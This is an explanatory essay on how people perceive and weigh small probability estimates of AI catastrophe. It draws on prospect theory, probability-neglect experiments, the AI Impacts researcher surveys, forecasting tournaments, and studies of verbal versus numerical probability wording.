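# How people react to small-probability estimates of AI catastrophe: overweighting and neglect

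## How people weigh small probabilities

Surveys of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts have repeatedly produced a median estimate of about 5% for the chance that advanced AI causes human extinction or something similarly bad. Some people consider a risk of that size an emergency, and others see no need to act on it. Psychologists and economists have found both responses in decades of research on small probabilities, mostly in studies of money gambles, insurance and medical risks. People often give an unlikely disaster more weight in their choices than its probability warrants, but they also often act as though it could not happen.

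The path from a figure like 5% to a person's action has four stages. A survey, forecaster or speaker gives the figure, which is the *stated probability*. The listener then forms a *believed probability*, which may differ because they distrust the source, have heard other numbers, or find the scenario easy to picture. The *decision weight* is how much this belief influences the listener's choice. The *action* is the choice itself, which may be a vote, a donation, a change of career, or doing nothing.

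The distinction matters because overestimating and overweighting a risk occur at different steps, even though both can lead to the same behavior, such as signing a petition. Someone who hears a well-founded 5% and comes away thinking the chance is 30% has overestimated the risk, and better information might correct that. Someone who accepts the 5% but chooses as if it were 11% has overweighted the risk, and repeating the correct figure will achieve little because they already have it. Dismissal, meaning acting as if a small stated probability were zero, can likewise come from disbelieving the number or from believing it and giving it no weight.

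### The weighting function

The idea of a decision weight comes from prospect theory, an account of choice under risk that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. In the older expected utility theory, a person multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. In prospect theory the person multiplies by a decision weight instead, and the weight is a distorted version of the probability. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave the distortion a formula. For losses it is

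w(p) = p^d / (p^d + (1 − p)^d)^(1/d), with d = 0.69

where p is the probability and w(p) its weight. If d were 1, weight and probability would be equal. With d below 1, the curve is steep near zero and near certainty and shallow in between. Take p = 5%. Then 0.05^0.69 is about 0.127 and 0.95^0.69 is about 0.965. Their sum, raised to the power 1/0.69, is about 1.136, and dividing 0.127 by 1.136 gives a weight of roughly 11.1%. The same calculation for other probabilities gives:

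| Probability of the loss | Decision weight | Weight divided by probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 15 million | about 1 in 89,000 | 168 |
| 1% | 4.0% | 4.0 |
| 5% | 11.1% | 2.2 |
| 10% | 17.0% | 1.7 |
| 50% | 45.4% | 0.9 |

People give disproportionate weight to a change from impossible to slightly possible, which is called the possibility effect. Going from no risk to a 1% risk adds 4.0 points of weight, while going from 5% to 6% adds only about 1.3. Tversky and Kahneman explained this by treating impossibility and certainty as natural boundaries, with each change in probability mattering less the further it lies from one of them. Changes further from zero therefore have a smaller effect, and doubling a risk from 5% to 10% raises its weight only about 1.5 times.

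The formula summarizes the choices of 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford. Over three sessions, each student chose between gambles and sure amounts of money, and where they switched from one to the other showed what the gamble was worth to them. The median student treated a 5% chance of losing $100 as equivalent to losing $8 for certain, although the average loss is $5. When the chance of a loss was 10% or less, the students took the cautious option 80% of the time.

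How far this applies to AI is uncertain. The stakes were money, and Tversky and Kahneman described the formula as a reasonably good approximation for probabilities between 5% and 95%. The usual estimate for AI catastrophe is at the lower edge of that range. The 1% row of the table is an extrapolation below it, and the top row is a very large extrapolation.

### When people ignore the risk

The formula gives every small probability a weight larger than the probability itself, and the ratio between the two grows as the probability shrinks. A probability of 1 in 15 million, the sort of figure that can enter the AI debate when researchers ask for odds as "1 in X", gets a weight more than a hundred times its size. The formula therefore cannot represent a person who dismisses such a risk.

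Kahneman and Tversky had already written in their 1979 article that people either ignore highly unlikely events or overweight them, and in 1992 they again warned that people could do either with very small probabilities. There is a hint of this in their own data, where three of the 25 students mostly chose to risk the unlikely losses instead of playing safe.

Insurance experiments show the split much more clearly. McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993), in *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, had people bid real money for insurance against a fixed loss of $4, at probabilities from 1% to 90%. Average bids stayed close to the expected loss except at 1%, where some people bid zero and others bid far more than the expected loss. The experimenters then raised the loss to $40, so the expected loss at 1% was 40 cents. The bids split again, and 50 rounds of experience did not bring the two groups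 together.

A researcher who reported only the mean bid might conclude that the typical participant moderately overweighted the risk, when many had ignored it and others had paid heavily to remove it. An average could hide the same split in reactions to a small estimate of AI catastrophe. But the experiment found the split at 1%, and average bids at the higher probabilities looked unremarkable, so it is better evidence about how people might treat a 1% estimate than a 5% one.

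It also used probabilities that the participants knew exactly, which nobody can offer for AI. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* reports an insurance experiment with large stakes that included both exact and ambiguous probabilities. In both cases, many participants would pay nothing and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the probabilities were ambiguous, fewer people paid nothing, and those who did pay offered more. If that pattern holds outside insurance, doubt about the right number should, on balance, make people more concerned about a remote disaster. This doesn't apply to people who have concluded that the risk is nil, because they no longer face an ambiguous risk.

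The legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes the split as a matter of thresholds in *Probability Neglect* (2002). He writes that people tend to sort situations into "safe" and "unsafe", so they can suddenly start to worry about a risk they had ignored, even if it hasn't grown much. He cites a study in which 90% of people said they would not wear a seat belt when told that the chance of dying was 0.00000025 per trip. That figure is accurate enough for one trip, but people take tens of thousands of trips in a lifetime.

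### Probability neglect

Sunstein's essay is mainly about probability neglect, in which people who have noticed a risk react to how bad or vivid the outcome is and give little weight to how likely it is. This differs from overestimating the probability. A person who has just seen a burning house may overestimate how common fires are. Under probability neglect, the person might give the right figure if asked but make little use of it when choosing what to do. Sunstein concedes that in practice it is often hard to tell which of the two is happening.

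His clearest demonstration comes from Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*. Participants said how much they would pay to avoid taking part in an imaginary experiment. For some, the experiment carried a chance of a $20 penalty; for others, a chance of a short, painful but harmless electric shock. The median payments were:

| Outcome to avoid | 1% chance | 99% chance |
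| --- | --- | --- |
| $20 penalty | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

Under the 1992 formula, if payments rise in proportion to decision weights, the payment at 1% should be about 4% of the payment at 99%. It was about 6% for the penalty, which is close given that the answers were round numbers, but 70% for the shock. Ordinary overweighting, as measured with money, falls far short of explaining the shock result. Sunstein and Zeckhauser make the general point that nothing in prospect theory suggests the ratio of two weights should change dramatically with the nature of the risk or its description.

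In another experiment in the same article, people chose between $50 and a kiss from a favourite film star. Most chose the money when they were certain to get their choice, but the kiss when they had only a 1% chance of getting it. Many Labs 2, a project published in 2018 in which dozens of laboratories repeated well-known experiments, did not reproduce this reversal. The failure weakens the broader theory that emotion makes people less sensitive to differences in probability, for both good and bad outcomes. It does not change the figures above from the shock experiment, which the project did not repeat.

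Sunstein's own experiment gave a milder result. He asked 83 law students how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Some faced a risk of 1 in a million and others 1 in 100,000, and half of the descriptions emphasized how gruesome and painful the cancer was. With the plain description, a tenfold increase in risk raised the average payment from about $71 to $194. With the gruesome one, it rose from about $133 to $241. Sunstein had predicted this smaller proportional rise, but the difference between the two rises was not statistically significant. Under both descriptions, the average payment less than tripled when the risk rose tenfold.

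So people can respond in much the same way to very different probabilities even without strong emotion. Sunstein also cites research by Howard Kunreuther and colleagues in which people offered about the same insurance premium for risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million. Each participant saw only one of these figures, and any of them just seems small on its own. This kind of neglect may come less from fear than from having nothing to compare the number with.

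Worry can also be less sensitive to probability than behaviour is. In a study of risky investments that Sunstein describes, the prices people would pay depended on the probabilities of gain and loss, but the worry they reported hardly did. Researchers who measure reactions to AI risk by asking people how worried they are may therefore find more neglect of probability than people's choices would show.

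### Distorted weighting or no weighting

The shock figures can be interpreted in two ways. Rottenstreich and Hsee propose that emotional outcomes make the weighting curve more curved, so people become more sensitive to the change from impossible to possible and less sensitive to changes in the middle of the range. Sunstein proposes that people largely stop using the probability. Either way, a graph of the average response would look nearly flat, so telling the two apart requires many choices from each individual.

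*How Affect Shapes Risky Choice* (Suter, Pachur and Hertwig, 2015) compared choices about drug side effects with matching choices about money. In Basel, 82 students first said how much they would pay to avoid each of twelve side effects, such as fever, insomnia and memory loss. Each student then made 44 choices between two medicines, for example one with a 15% chance of fever and another with a 10% chance of diarrhoea. Each also made 44 matching choices in which the amounts they had named replaced the side effects, so a student who would pay 15 francs to avoid fever now faced a 15% chance of losing 15 francs. If only the monetary value of the outcomes mattered, the two sets of choices should have agreed, but students picked the corresponding option only 55% of the time.

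The researchers then tested which of two rules better described each student. One was prospect theory, with a weighting curve fitted to that student. The other was the minimax rule, under which a person picks the option whose worst outcome is less bad and ignores the probabilities entirely. Among students who saw the side effects without prices attached, the results were:

| Best description of the student's choices | Money losses | Side effects |
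| --- | --- | --- |
| Prospect theory | 95% | 29% |
| Minimax rule | 0% | 31% |
| Neither | 5% | 40% |

On this evidence, some people do neglect probabilities outright, but they are a minority. About as many students still weighed probabilities when choosing between medicines, and neither rule explained the largest group's choices better than the assumption that they chose at random. Suter and colleagues also tested whether the neglect arose simply because side effects such as fever have no price. They showed other students the side effects alongside the students' own prices for them, and the proportions were similar.

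The researchers acknowledge that emotion may not be the whole cause, because side effects and money differ in other ways. But they also found that people were less sensitive to probability for upsetting money losses than for milder ones, which is harder to explain by the subject matter. If an estimate of AI risk falls from 10% to 1%, a person with a distorted weighting curve responds, though less than they should, while a person who follows minimax does not respond at all until the estimate reaches zero.

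### Attitudes to risk or difficult sums

Economists are again debating what the weighting curve measures. *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) compared lotteries with riskless copies of them. In a lottery, a participant might face 100 boxes, ten of which hold $25, and receive the contents of one box picked at random. In the riskless copy, the participant receives the average of all the boxes, which is $2.50 for certain. Participants overvalued the copy much as they overvalued the lottery, and those who made larger errors with one tended to make larger errors with the other. Oprea concluded that much of what looks like an attitude to risk is a mistake people make when an option is hard to value.

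Uri Simonsohn soon replied on the blog Data Colada, describing work with three colleagues. He pointed out that 75% of the participants had made errors on the comprehension questions. Among the other 25%, the median participant valued the riskless copies correctly and the lotteries as prospect theory predicts. Careless answers can also look like overweighting. Someone who picks a value at random for a 10% chance of $25 will usually pick one that is too high, because most of the scale lies above the expected value of $2.50.

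In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) answered that the result depended on using the median. With the mean, even participants who had made no errors misvalued the riskless copies in the direction that prospect theory predicts. He added that the questions were meant to train participants, whose error rate fell as they went along.

Both sides agree that people overvalue small chances in money lotteries, but they disagree about why. If people do so because the task is difficult, presenting a 5% risk more clearly should bring the weight they give it closer to 5%. If the cause is their attitude to risk, they may understand a clear presentation and still overweight the risk. The warning about random answers applies in either case, because inattentive respondents can make a survey appear to show overweighting of small risks even when none of them overweights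 those risks.

### The problem of a benchmark

Overreaction is easy to identify in an insurance experiment. A 1% chance of losing $40 is an average loss of 40 cents, so a bid of $5 for insurance is far too high for anyone without an extreme dislike of risk. There is no comparable benchmark for a catastrophe that could kill everyone. A 5% chance that all eight billion people die amounts to 400 million expected deaths, and that leaves out everyone who would otherwise have been born later. Strong concern alone does not prove overweighting, because a person who believes the 5% estimate and is deeply alarmed by it may be weighting it correctly.

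Weak concern is also hard to interpret. Sunstein observes that an individual may sensibly ignore a risk of 1 in 500,000, while a regulator responsible for 200 million people should not, because it means 400 expected cases across that population. AI is a little different, because a 5% risk is not remote even for one person. But someone who believes that figure may see nothing useful to do about it, so their inaction is weak evidence of how much weight they give it.

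Researchers can test whether reactions change sensibly with the probability by telling separate groups that the risk is 1%, 5% or 10% and comparing their responses. If they ask whether people support a treaty, getting the same answer at all three levels is not necessarily a sign of neglect, because even a 1% risk means 80 million expected deaths and a reasonable person might think the treaty worthwhile at any of these levels. Asking how much cost or delay people would accept gives the answers more room to vary. Researchers would also have to ask what probability each person believes after hearing the stated one, because otherwise a group that distrusts the 10% figure could look insensitive to it.

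Under the 1992 formula, doubling the risk in such a test should multiply its weight by roughly 1.5. But Tversky and Kahneman fitted the formula to money gambles with losses of no more than $400. If people respond to extinction more as they do to the electric shock than to the $20 penalty, the weight will increase by less.

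## Where the 5% estimate comes from and how far the question shapes it

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led four surveys of AI researchers, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 survey is the largest with published results, which appear in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, an October 2025 journal article by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. Grace said that month that the 2024 results were coming soon, so the figures here are from 2023 and earlier.

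For the 2023 survey, the team looked up everyone who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. They found 18,459 working email addresses and offered $50 for taking part. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. Of those contacted, 2,778 people (15%) responded.

### What the survey asked

One question concerned "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to assume that it would exist at some point. They then said how positive or negative they expected "the overall impact of this to be on humanity, in the long run" by dividing 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5%.

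Nearly all respondents also received one of three more direct questions, assigned at random. Each asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but the stated cause or the deadline varied. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) give the details in an earlier version of the article:

| Question in 2023 | Respondents | Median | Mean |
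| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Extremely bad" outcome, as one of five | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from "future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The same, from "future AI advances", "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The median for an "extremely bad" outcome was also 5% in 2016 and 2022. AI Impacts added the direct questions in 2022, and the medians that year were 5% for AI advances and 10% for loss of control. It added the 100-year version in 2023.

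In both years, people asked about loss of control gave higher probabilities of catastrophe than people asked about AI advances in general. These answers are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause a catastrophe. Naming a mechanism may have made the catastrophe easier to imagine. Some people may also have thought they were being asked how likely a catastrophe is once control has been lost.

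The means are also hard to reconcile. The mean probability for the "extremely bad" category was 9%, compared with 14% to 19% on the direct questions, although largely the same people answered both kinds. That category covers extinction and anything comparable, and respondents had to assume that very powerful AI would exist, both of which should raise the answer. The likely reason for the lower mean is that respondents also had to leave room for four other outcomes. The way a survey asks for a probability, called its *elicitation format*, seems to have changed the average by a factor of almost two among people who work with numbers for a living.

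### What the median hides

Respondents disagreed widely on the question about AI advances. The median answer was 5%, but the mean was 16.2%. Half of the respondents answered 5% or less, so the other half must have averaged at least 27%. A quarter of the respondents gave 19% or more.

The median can also stay the same while opinions change. Between 2022 and 2023, the median for an "extremely bad" outcome remained at 5%, although the mean fell from 14% to 9% and the share of respondents who gave it at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can stay at 5% until enough of them switch to another one. Grace and colleagues also cite a 2019 survey by another team, which drew on two of the same conferences and found a lower median of 2% for an "extremely bad" outcome.

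It is also unclear how much of the 5% is a forecast of literal extinction. Grace acknowledges this in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, her October 2025 reply to the survey's critics, and adds that some respondents wrote in other dangers.

### Who answered, and who refused

The survey had a 15% response rate, so worried researchers could have pushed the figure up by replying more often than others. Grace's best evidence against this is that respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5% on the extinction questions. People with so little interest in the subject are unlikely to have taken the survey because of it.

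This evidence is less informative about researchers who ignored the invitation because they find the subject silly. Invitations named the organisers and linked to earlier surveys, so some recipients could have guessed the subject. In 2024 AI Impacts asked people who declined to take part for their reasons. Only 12 gave any, and two of them said they wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from such research.

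Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he felt that many of the questions adopted the outlook of people already worried about existential risk. Researchers led from University College London also criticised the framing in 2026. AI Impacts can partly answer such criticism. Half of the respondents considered everyday harms such as misinformation and inequality before any question mentioned extinction, and the direct questions do not require anyone to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist. But those questions name the catastrophe and then ask for a number, which may make it seem a more serious possibility than respondents would otherwise have thought.

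### Percentages and odds

The largest known effect of question format comes from a survey of the public. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts) estimated risks to humanity and tried to persuade each other. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views.

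The organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates. When asked for percentages, the graduates gave a median of 5% for human extinction from any cause by 2100, and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, the organisers showed people from the same sample ten known probabilities, including the chance of dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and the chance that a random newborn becomes US president (1 in 10 million). They then asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, which are 750,000 and 600,000 times lower than the first answers.

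One possible reason is that the percentage format pushed the first answers up. People's estimates drift toward numbers that a question brings to mind, which psychologists call anchoring. A request for a percentage suggests whole numbers from 0 to 100, so someone who thinks extinction is possible but very unlikely may choose 1%, 2% or 5% because those are the small numbers they think of. Anything below 1% needs a decimal, which is why *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) suggests that frequencies may be more useful for such small probabilities.

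Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, favours this explanation in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He says that people who give a low probability often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. His example is Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who told an interviewer that she was an optimist about the risk of AI causing extinction and put it at about 15%.

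The rare examples could equally have pulled the later answers down. The median answer, 1 in 15 million, is only slightly lower than the odds of a newborn becoming president. When the institute repeated the exercise without the rarest examples, several people chose the lowest number left on the list. They may have meant only that AI extinction was less likely than everything they had been shown, in which case their answers depended on which examples were listed.

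The follow-up changed the format and added examples at the same time, so it cannot show how much each contributed. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* suggested separating the two effects by giving one group rare examples expressed as percentages and another group common examples expressed as odds.

Examples can also improve a forecast. During the interview, Rodriguez guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below 1 in a million. When she heard the figure for lightning, she raised her guess to 1 in 70,000, and Karger said the answer was around 1 in 50,000. The comparison helped because people count deaths from both stings and lightning. There is no such record for AI extinction, so nobody knows whether examples make estimates of its probability more accurate.

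There is also a reason to doubt that 1 in 30 million could be anyone's considered estimate. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert's calculation gives the probability of a disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability is

P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose someone's argument implies a risk of 1 in 30 million, but they allow a 1% chance that the argument is flawed and think the risk would be 1% if it were. The possibility of a flaw then contributes a risk of 1 in 10,000, about 3,000 times the original estimate. Few people have arguments about AI secure enough to support odds in the tens of millions.

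### Could researchers mean less than 5%?

If graduates can say 5% and then 1 in 15 million, AI researchers might also say 5% when they mean something much smaller. As of September 2024, the institute had not tried the odds format on experts or superforecasters. An employee, commenting in a personal capacity, thought experts would be less affected because most had already formed views. Another commenter replied that the effect was so large that experts could be much less affected and still change their answers by a factor of thousands.

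Grace gives four reasons in the AI Impacts FAQ for thinking that this is not a big problem. The first is that someone who believes the chance is 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would naturally enter 0 or 1, and it is hard to see how they would get to 5. This is convincing for people who have a tiny number in mind, but if Karger is right, many people start with a feeling that something is unlikely and then look for a number to match it. The graduates' first median was also 5%, although we can't tell from the medians how many of the people who said 5% later switched to odds in the millions.

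Grace next argues that if 5% really means less than 1%, it is unclear what the many researchers who gave answers like 10% or 50% meant. This is her strongest point, but it is better evidence for taking the higher answers literally than for trusting the median. On the "extremely bad" question, 58% of respondents gave at least 5% and 38% gave at least 10%, so about a fifth gave at least 5% but less than 10%. If that fifth had meant something tiny, the median would fall below 5%, while more than a third of researchers would still be giving 10% or more. Grace thinks it would be strange for so many true beliefs to lie above 10% and so few around 5%. It would be less strange if researchers were divided between those who find the scenario credible and those who consider it fantasy.

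Grace also notes, fairly, that to her knowledge the format effect has been observed only once, and that the odds format may not be the more reliable one. The exercise with a shorter list of examples supports her second point, since people who choose the lowest number on offer are not revealing a precise belief. But it also suggests that answers about extinction, including those given as percentages, depend heavily on the numbers people see.

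Finally, researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave a median of 9% on the extinction questions, compared with 5% for those who had thought little. We would expect the opposite if seeing more rare events greatly lowered people's estimates. But people may think about AI risk because it worries them, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge about a similar result. Thinking about AI is also different from practising with small probabilities. Superforecasters have had that practice, and in the tournament their median for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, compared with 3% for AI experts. They were answering a narrower question and knew less about AI, so practice may not explain the gap.

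Grace's reply makes it unlikely that researchers' concern comes mainly from being asked for a percentage. It gives weaker support for 5% as the exact median. The share of researchers who gave at least 10%, which ranged from 38% to 51% across the four questions, is harder to attribute to the question format.

### Can anyone check these forecasts?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the use of any such number in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argue, among other things, that the usual ways of scoring forecasters barely penalise inflated estimates of rare events, so a good record is weak evidence that a forecaster can judge such events well.

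The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, barely penalizes forecasts that are many times too high for rare events. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the true probability is q and the forecast is f, the average penalty for the error is (f − q)². For an event with a true probability of 1 in 10,000, a forecast of 5% is 500 times too high, but the penalty is only about 0.0025. Forecasting a 60% chance of heads for a fair coin adds a penalty of 0.01, which is four times as large. A forecaster could therefore be very accurate on ordinary questions and very inaccurate on rare events without much damage to their score.

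This depends partly on which score one uses. Under a logarithmic score, the penalty is about 0.05 for the 5% forecast and about 0.02 for the coin forecast, so the rare event matters more. Asking many questions also helps. If someone gives a 5% chance to each of 200 unrelated events, about ten should happen, and if none do, the forecaster has almost certainly been overestimating. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that his colleagues were testing formats on rare events with known answers, and that in early results from a few hundred people, some formats had produced more accurate forecasts than others.

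No scoring method can fully test estimates of extinction risk, because extinction happens at most once and no one would be left to score the forecasts. This applies to the low estimates too. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions about the near future, and that record doesn't show whether their 0.38% estimate is too high or too low.

Grace accepts that researchers' forecasts are unreliable but thinks they are still worth having. People had often assumed that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction, and the survey showed that this was false. She adds that any decision to rush or regulate a technology depends on a guess about its dangers, stated or not. This is a good case for investigating the risk but doesn't justify treating 5% as a measurement, and Grace advises against acting on the exact numbers.

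### Different outcomes and deadlines

Estimates of AI risk also differ because they refer to different events. In the tournament, the experts' median probability by 2100 was 6% for human extinction from any cause and 20% for a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The superforecasters' medians were 1% and 9%. If headlines called both events "catastrophe", the same person could look several times more or less worried depending on which estimate was reported.

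The deadline can matter even more. In a later project, the institute brought together 22 people with opposing views on AI. The concerned group put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. The institute also asked about the next 1,000 years and a wider set of outcomes, including the loss of half the population along with a large fall in wellbeing. The concerned group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%. Three of the four AI Impacts questions have no deadline, so a sceptic who thinks the danger is centuries away could give a high answer to them and a tiny one to a question about this century without contradiction.

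## What changes when the risk is put in numbers or in words

A survey produces a percentage, but a briefing or a newspaper summary may replace it with a word. Climate scientists and intelligence analysts have official scales for doing this. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, set out the scale for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. American intelligence agencies follow ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Neither scale was written with AI in mind, but both have terms that fit a 5% chance:

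| Term | Range | Scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Unlikely" | 0–33% | IPCC |
| "Very unlikely" | 0–10% | IPCC |
| "Extremely unlikely" (an optional extra) | 0–5% | IPCC |
| "Remote" or "almost no chance" | 1–5% | US intelligence |
| "Very unlikely" or "highly improbable" | 5–20% | US intelligence |

The IPCC's categories overlap, so IPCC writers could describe a 5% risk with any of three terms. On the American scale, 5% falls on a boundary, so an analyst could call it "remote" or "very unlikely". The term "very unlikely" appears on both scales, but it means at most 10% on the IPCC scale and as much as 20% on the American one.

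Words can also hide large disagreements. The IPCC's lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers probabilities up to 1%. It would describe both the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate for AI extinction and the college graduates' estimate of 1 in 30 million, although the first is more than 100,000 times the second. The American scale starts at 1%, so it has no term for either estimate.

An IPCC author might not be allowed to use any of these words for AI. Mastrandrea and colleagues say that authors should give an event's likelihood only if they have high confidence in the estimate, which depends on the evidence and on how far experts agree. AI researchers disagree widely about extinction and have little direct evidence, so a report under these rules would probably describe only the state of the evidence. The looser American rules let an analyst call an event "remote" and admit to low confidence,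 but only in separate sentences, and an editor could easily cut the one about confidence.

### The direction of a phrase

"There is a chance" and "it is unlikely" can describe the same probability, but the first draws attention to the event happening and the second to its not happening. Psychologists call this directionality. *The Directionality of Verbal Probability Expressions* (Teigen and Brun, 1999) examined its effects on decisions and predictions. Researchers can test a phrase's directionality by asking people to complete a sentence that contains it. People usually complete "It is unlikely there will be a flood, because" with reasons why the area will stay dry, and "There is a chance of flood, because" with reasons why it might flood.

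In one of the experiments in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025), 481 British participants read either "unlikely" or "a small possibility". They took "unlikely" to mean a slightly higher probability (24% on average) than "a small possibility" (19%). Yet 97% of those who read "unlikely" chose a reason why the event might not happen, compared with 20% of those who read "a small possibility".

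Another experiment, with 802 people, included a numerical version. Each participant read one forecast about global warming reaching 3°C:

| Wording | Focused on it happening | Scientists thought to agree, out of 100 | Average concern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Unlikely" | 34% | 42 | 2.64 |
| "A small probability" | 75% | 59 | 2.66 |
| "A 10–33% probability" | 79% | 62 | 2.80 |

The number had the same effect as the positive phrase. If the same is true of AI, "a 5% chance of extinction" makes people think about extinction happening, while "extinction is very unlikely" makes them think about it not happening.

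It's less clear that this changes how worried people are. The differences in concern in the table are small enough to be due to chance, but in the next experiment, with 873 people, "a small probability" caused more concern than "unlikely". Juanchich and colleagues also cite a computer game in which players were less likely to evacuate when told a landslide was "unlikely" than when told it had "a small probability". The game is better evidence about how people act, though it gave players an obvious way to respond, which people don't have with AI.

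Juanchich and colleagues recommend positive phrases partly because "unlikely" makes climate scientists seem more divided. But AI researchers are divided about the risk of extinction, so wording that makes 5% sound like their shared view would mislead people.

### The number behind the word

Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, tested whether an official scale helps readers understand what probability an analyst means. They showed 1,202 people in the United States and Canada the scale NATO uses in intelligence reports, on which "unlikely" means 10–40% and "likely" means 60–90%, but some people saw only the terms, without the ranges. Everyone then read a fictional forecast that half of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive, or that half would die. The forecast gave the probability as a word, a numerical range or both, and participants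 said what probability they thought the analyst meant.

Among people who had seen the full scale, 40% of those given only the word made a best estimate inside the official range, compared with 69% of those given only the range and 69% of those given both. The typical reading of both "unlikely" and "likely" was about 50%, partly because 23% of the people given only a word answered exactly 50%, compared with 3% of those given only numbers. Some who answered 50% may have meant that they didn't know.

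In an earlier experiment that Mandel and Irwin describe, David Budescu and colleagues (2009) asked participants to interpret probability terms in sentences from IPCC reports. Some participants had no guide to the terms, some could consult the IPCC's table, and others saw the numerical range printed beside each term. The last group's interpretations were closest to the official ones, and that format also did better in a later study in 24 countries. If a report on AI risk calls extinction "very unlikely" and defines the term in an appendix, many readers will therefore probably have some other number in mind.

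Mandel and Irwin's lower range was 10–40%, well above the AI estimate, and the British participants in the climate experiments put plain "unlikely" at around 20%, so we can't conclude that people would take "extremely unlikely" to mean 50%. People don't always keep to the numbers they are given, either. Three in ten of those who got a range chose a best estimate outside it, even though the range was still on the screen.

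How people interpret a probability word also depends on the outcome it describes. *Lost in Translation*, a study of how people interpret the IPCC's terms, cites work by Harris and Corner (2011) on the severity effect, in which people take the same expression to mean a higher probability when the outcome is very bad than when it is more neutral. Mandel and Irwin found no difference between forecasts about survival and death, but half the group surviving is the same event as half dying, so neither outcome was worse.

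Extinction is about as severe as an outcome can be, so people may overestimate its risk by reading "very unlikely" as a higher probability in a sentence about AI than in a weather forecast. The phrase's directionality could offset this by lowering the decision weight. Someone might take "very unlikely" to mean 15% and still think mainly about extinction not happening.

### Forecasts that sound like advice

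A phrase that draws attention to the chance that an event won't happen can also sound like a recommendation to ignore the event. In two experiments with 258 and 601 participants, Collins and Mandel (2019, *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*) described a financial adviser who said that a stock was "unlikely" to rise substantially or gave a 20% or 25% chance that it would. Other participants got a high-probability version. In the second experiment, people who got words found the implied recommendation clearer than the probability, while people who got numbers found the probability clearer.

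Participants then learned what had happened to the stock and judged the adviser. When a stock with a low chance of rising rose anyway, the adviser who had given a number kept more credibility than the one who had said "unlikely". When it did not rise, participants found the adviser who had said "unlikely" more credible. The format did not affect credibility for high-probability forecasts.

For AI, this suggests that an expert who calls extinction "unlikely" may seem to be advising against action, even if they think a 5% risk justifies a great deal of it. Collins and Mandel suggest that experts give the forecast as a number and argue for any advice separately. But if AI causes no catastrophe for years, the public may give more credit to experts who said "unlikely" than to those who said "5%", although both forecasts fit that outcome equally well. This extrapolates well beyond the experiments,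 in which the event was welcome and the result arrived within a year.

Some intelligence professionals avoid numbers because they fear that officials will mistake a guess for a measurement. In 2015, the US Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts that it did not condone using percentages to express likelihood. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested this fear in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, with 407 national security professionals and 3,017 online participants. Participants who received numbers were less willing to approve risky actions and more interested in gathering information, the opposite of what we would expect if numbers created an illusion of rigour.

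Whether a numerical estimate makes officials more cautious about AI depends on which action they regard as risky. Numbers might make an official who is worried about new AI systems more reluctant to allow them, but they might equally make one who is worried about the economy more reluctant to restrict them. The greater interest in further information is more likely to apply to AI, since either official could ask for more research.

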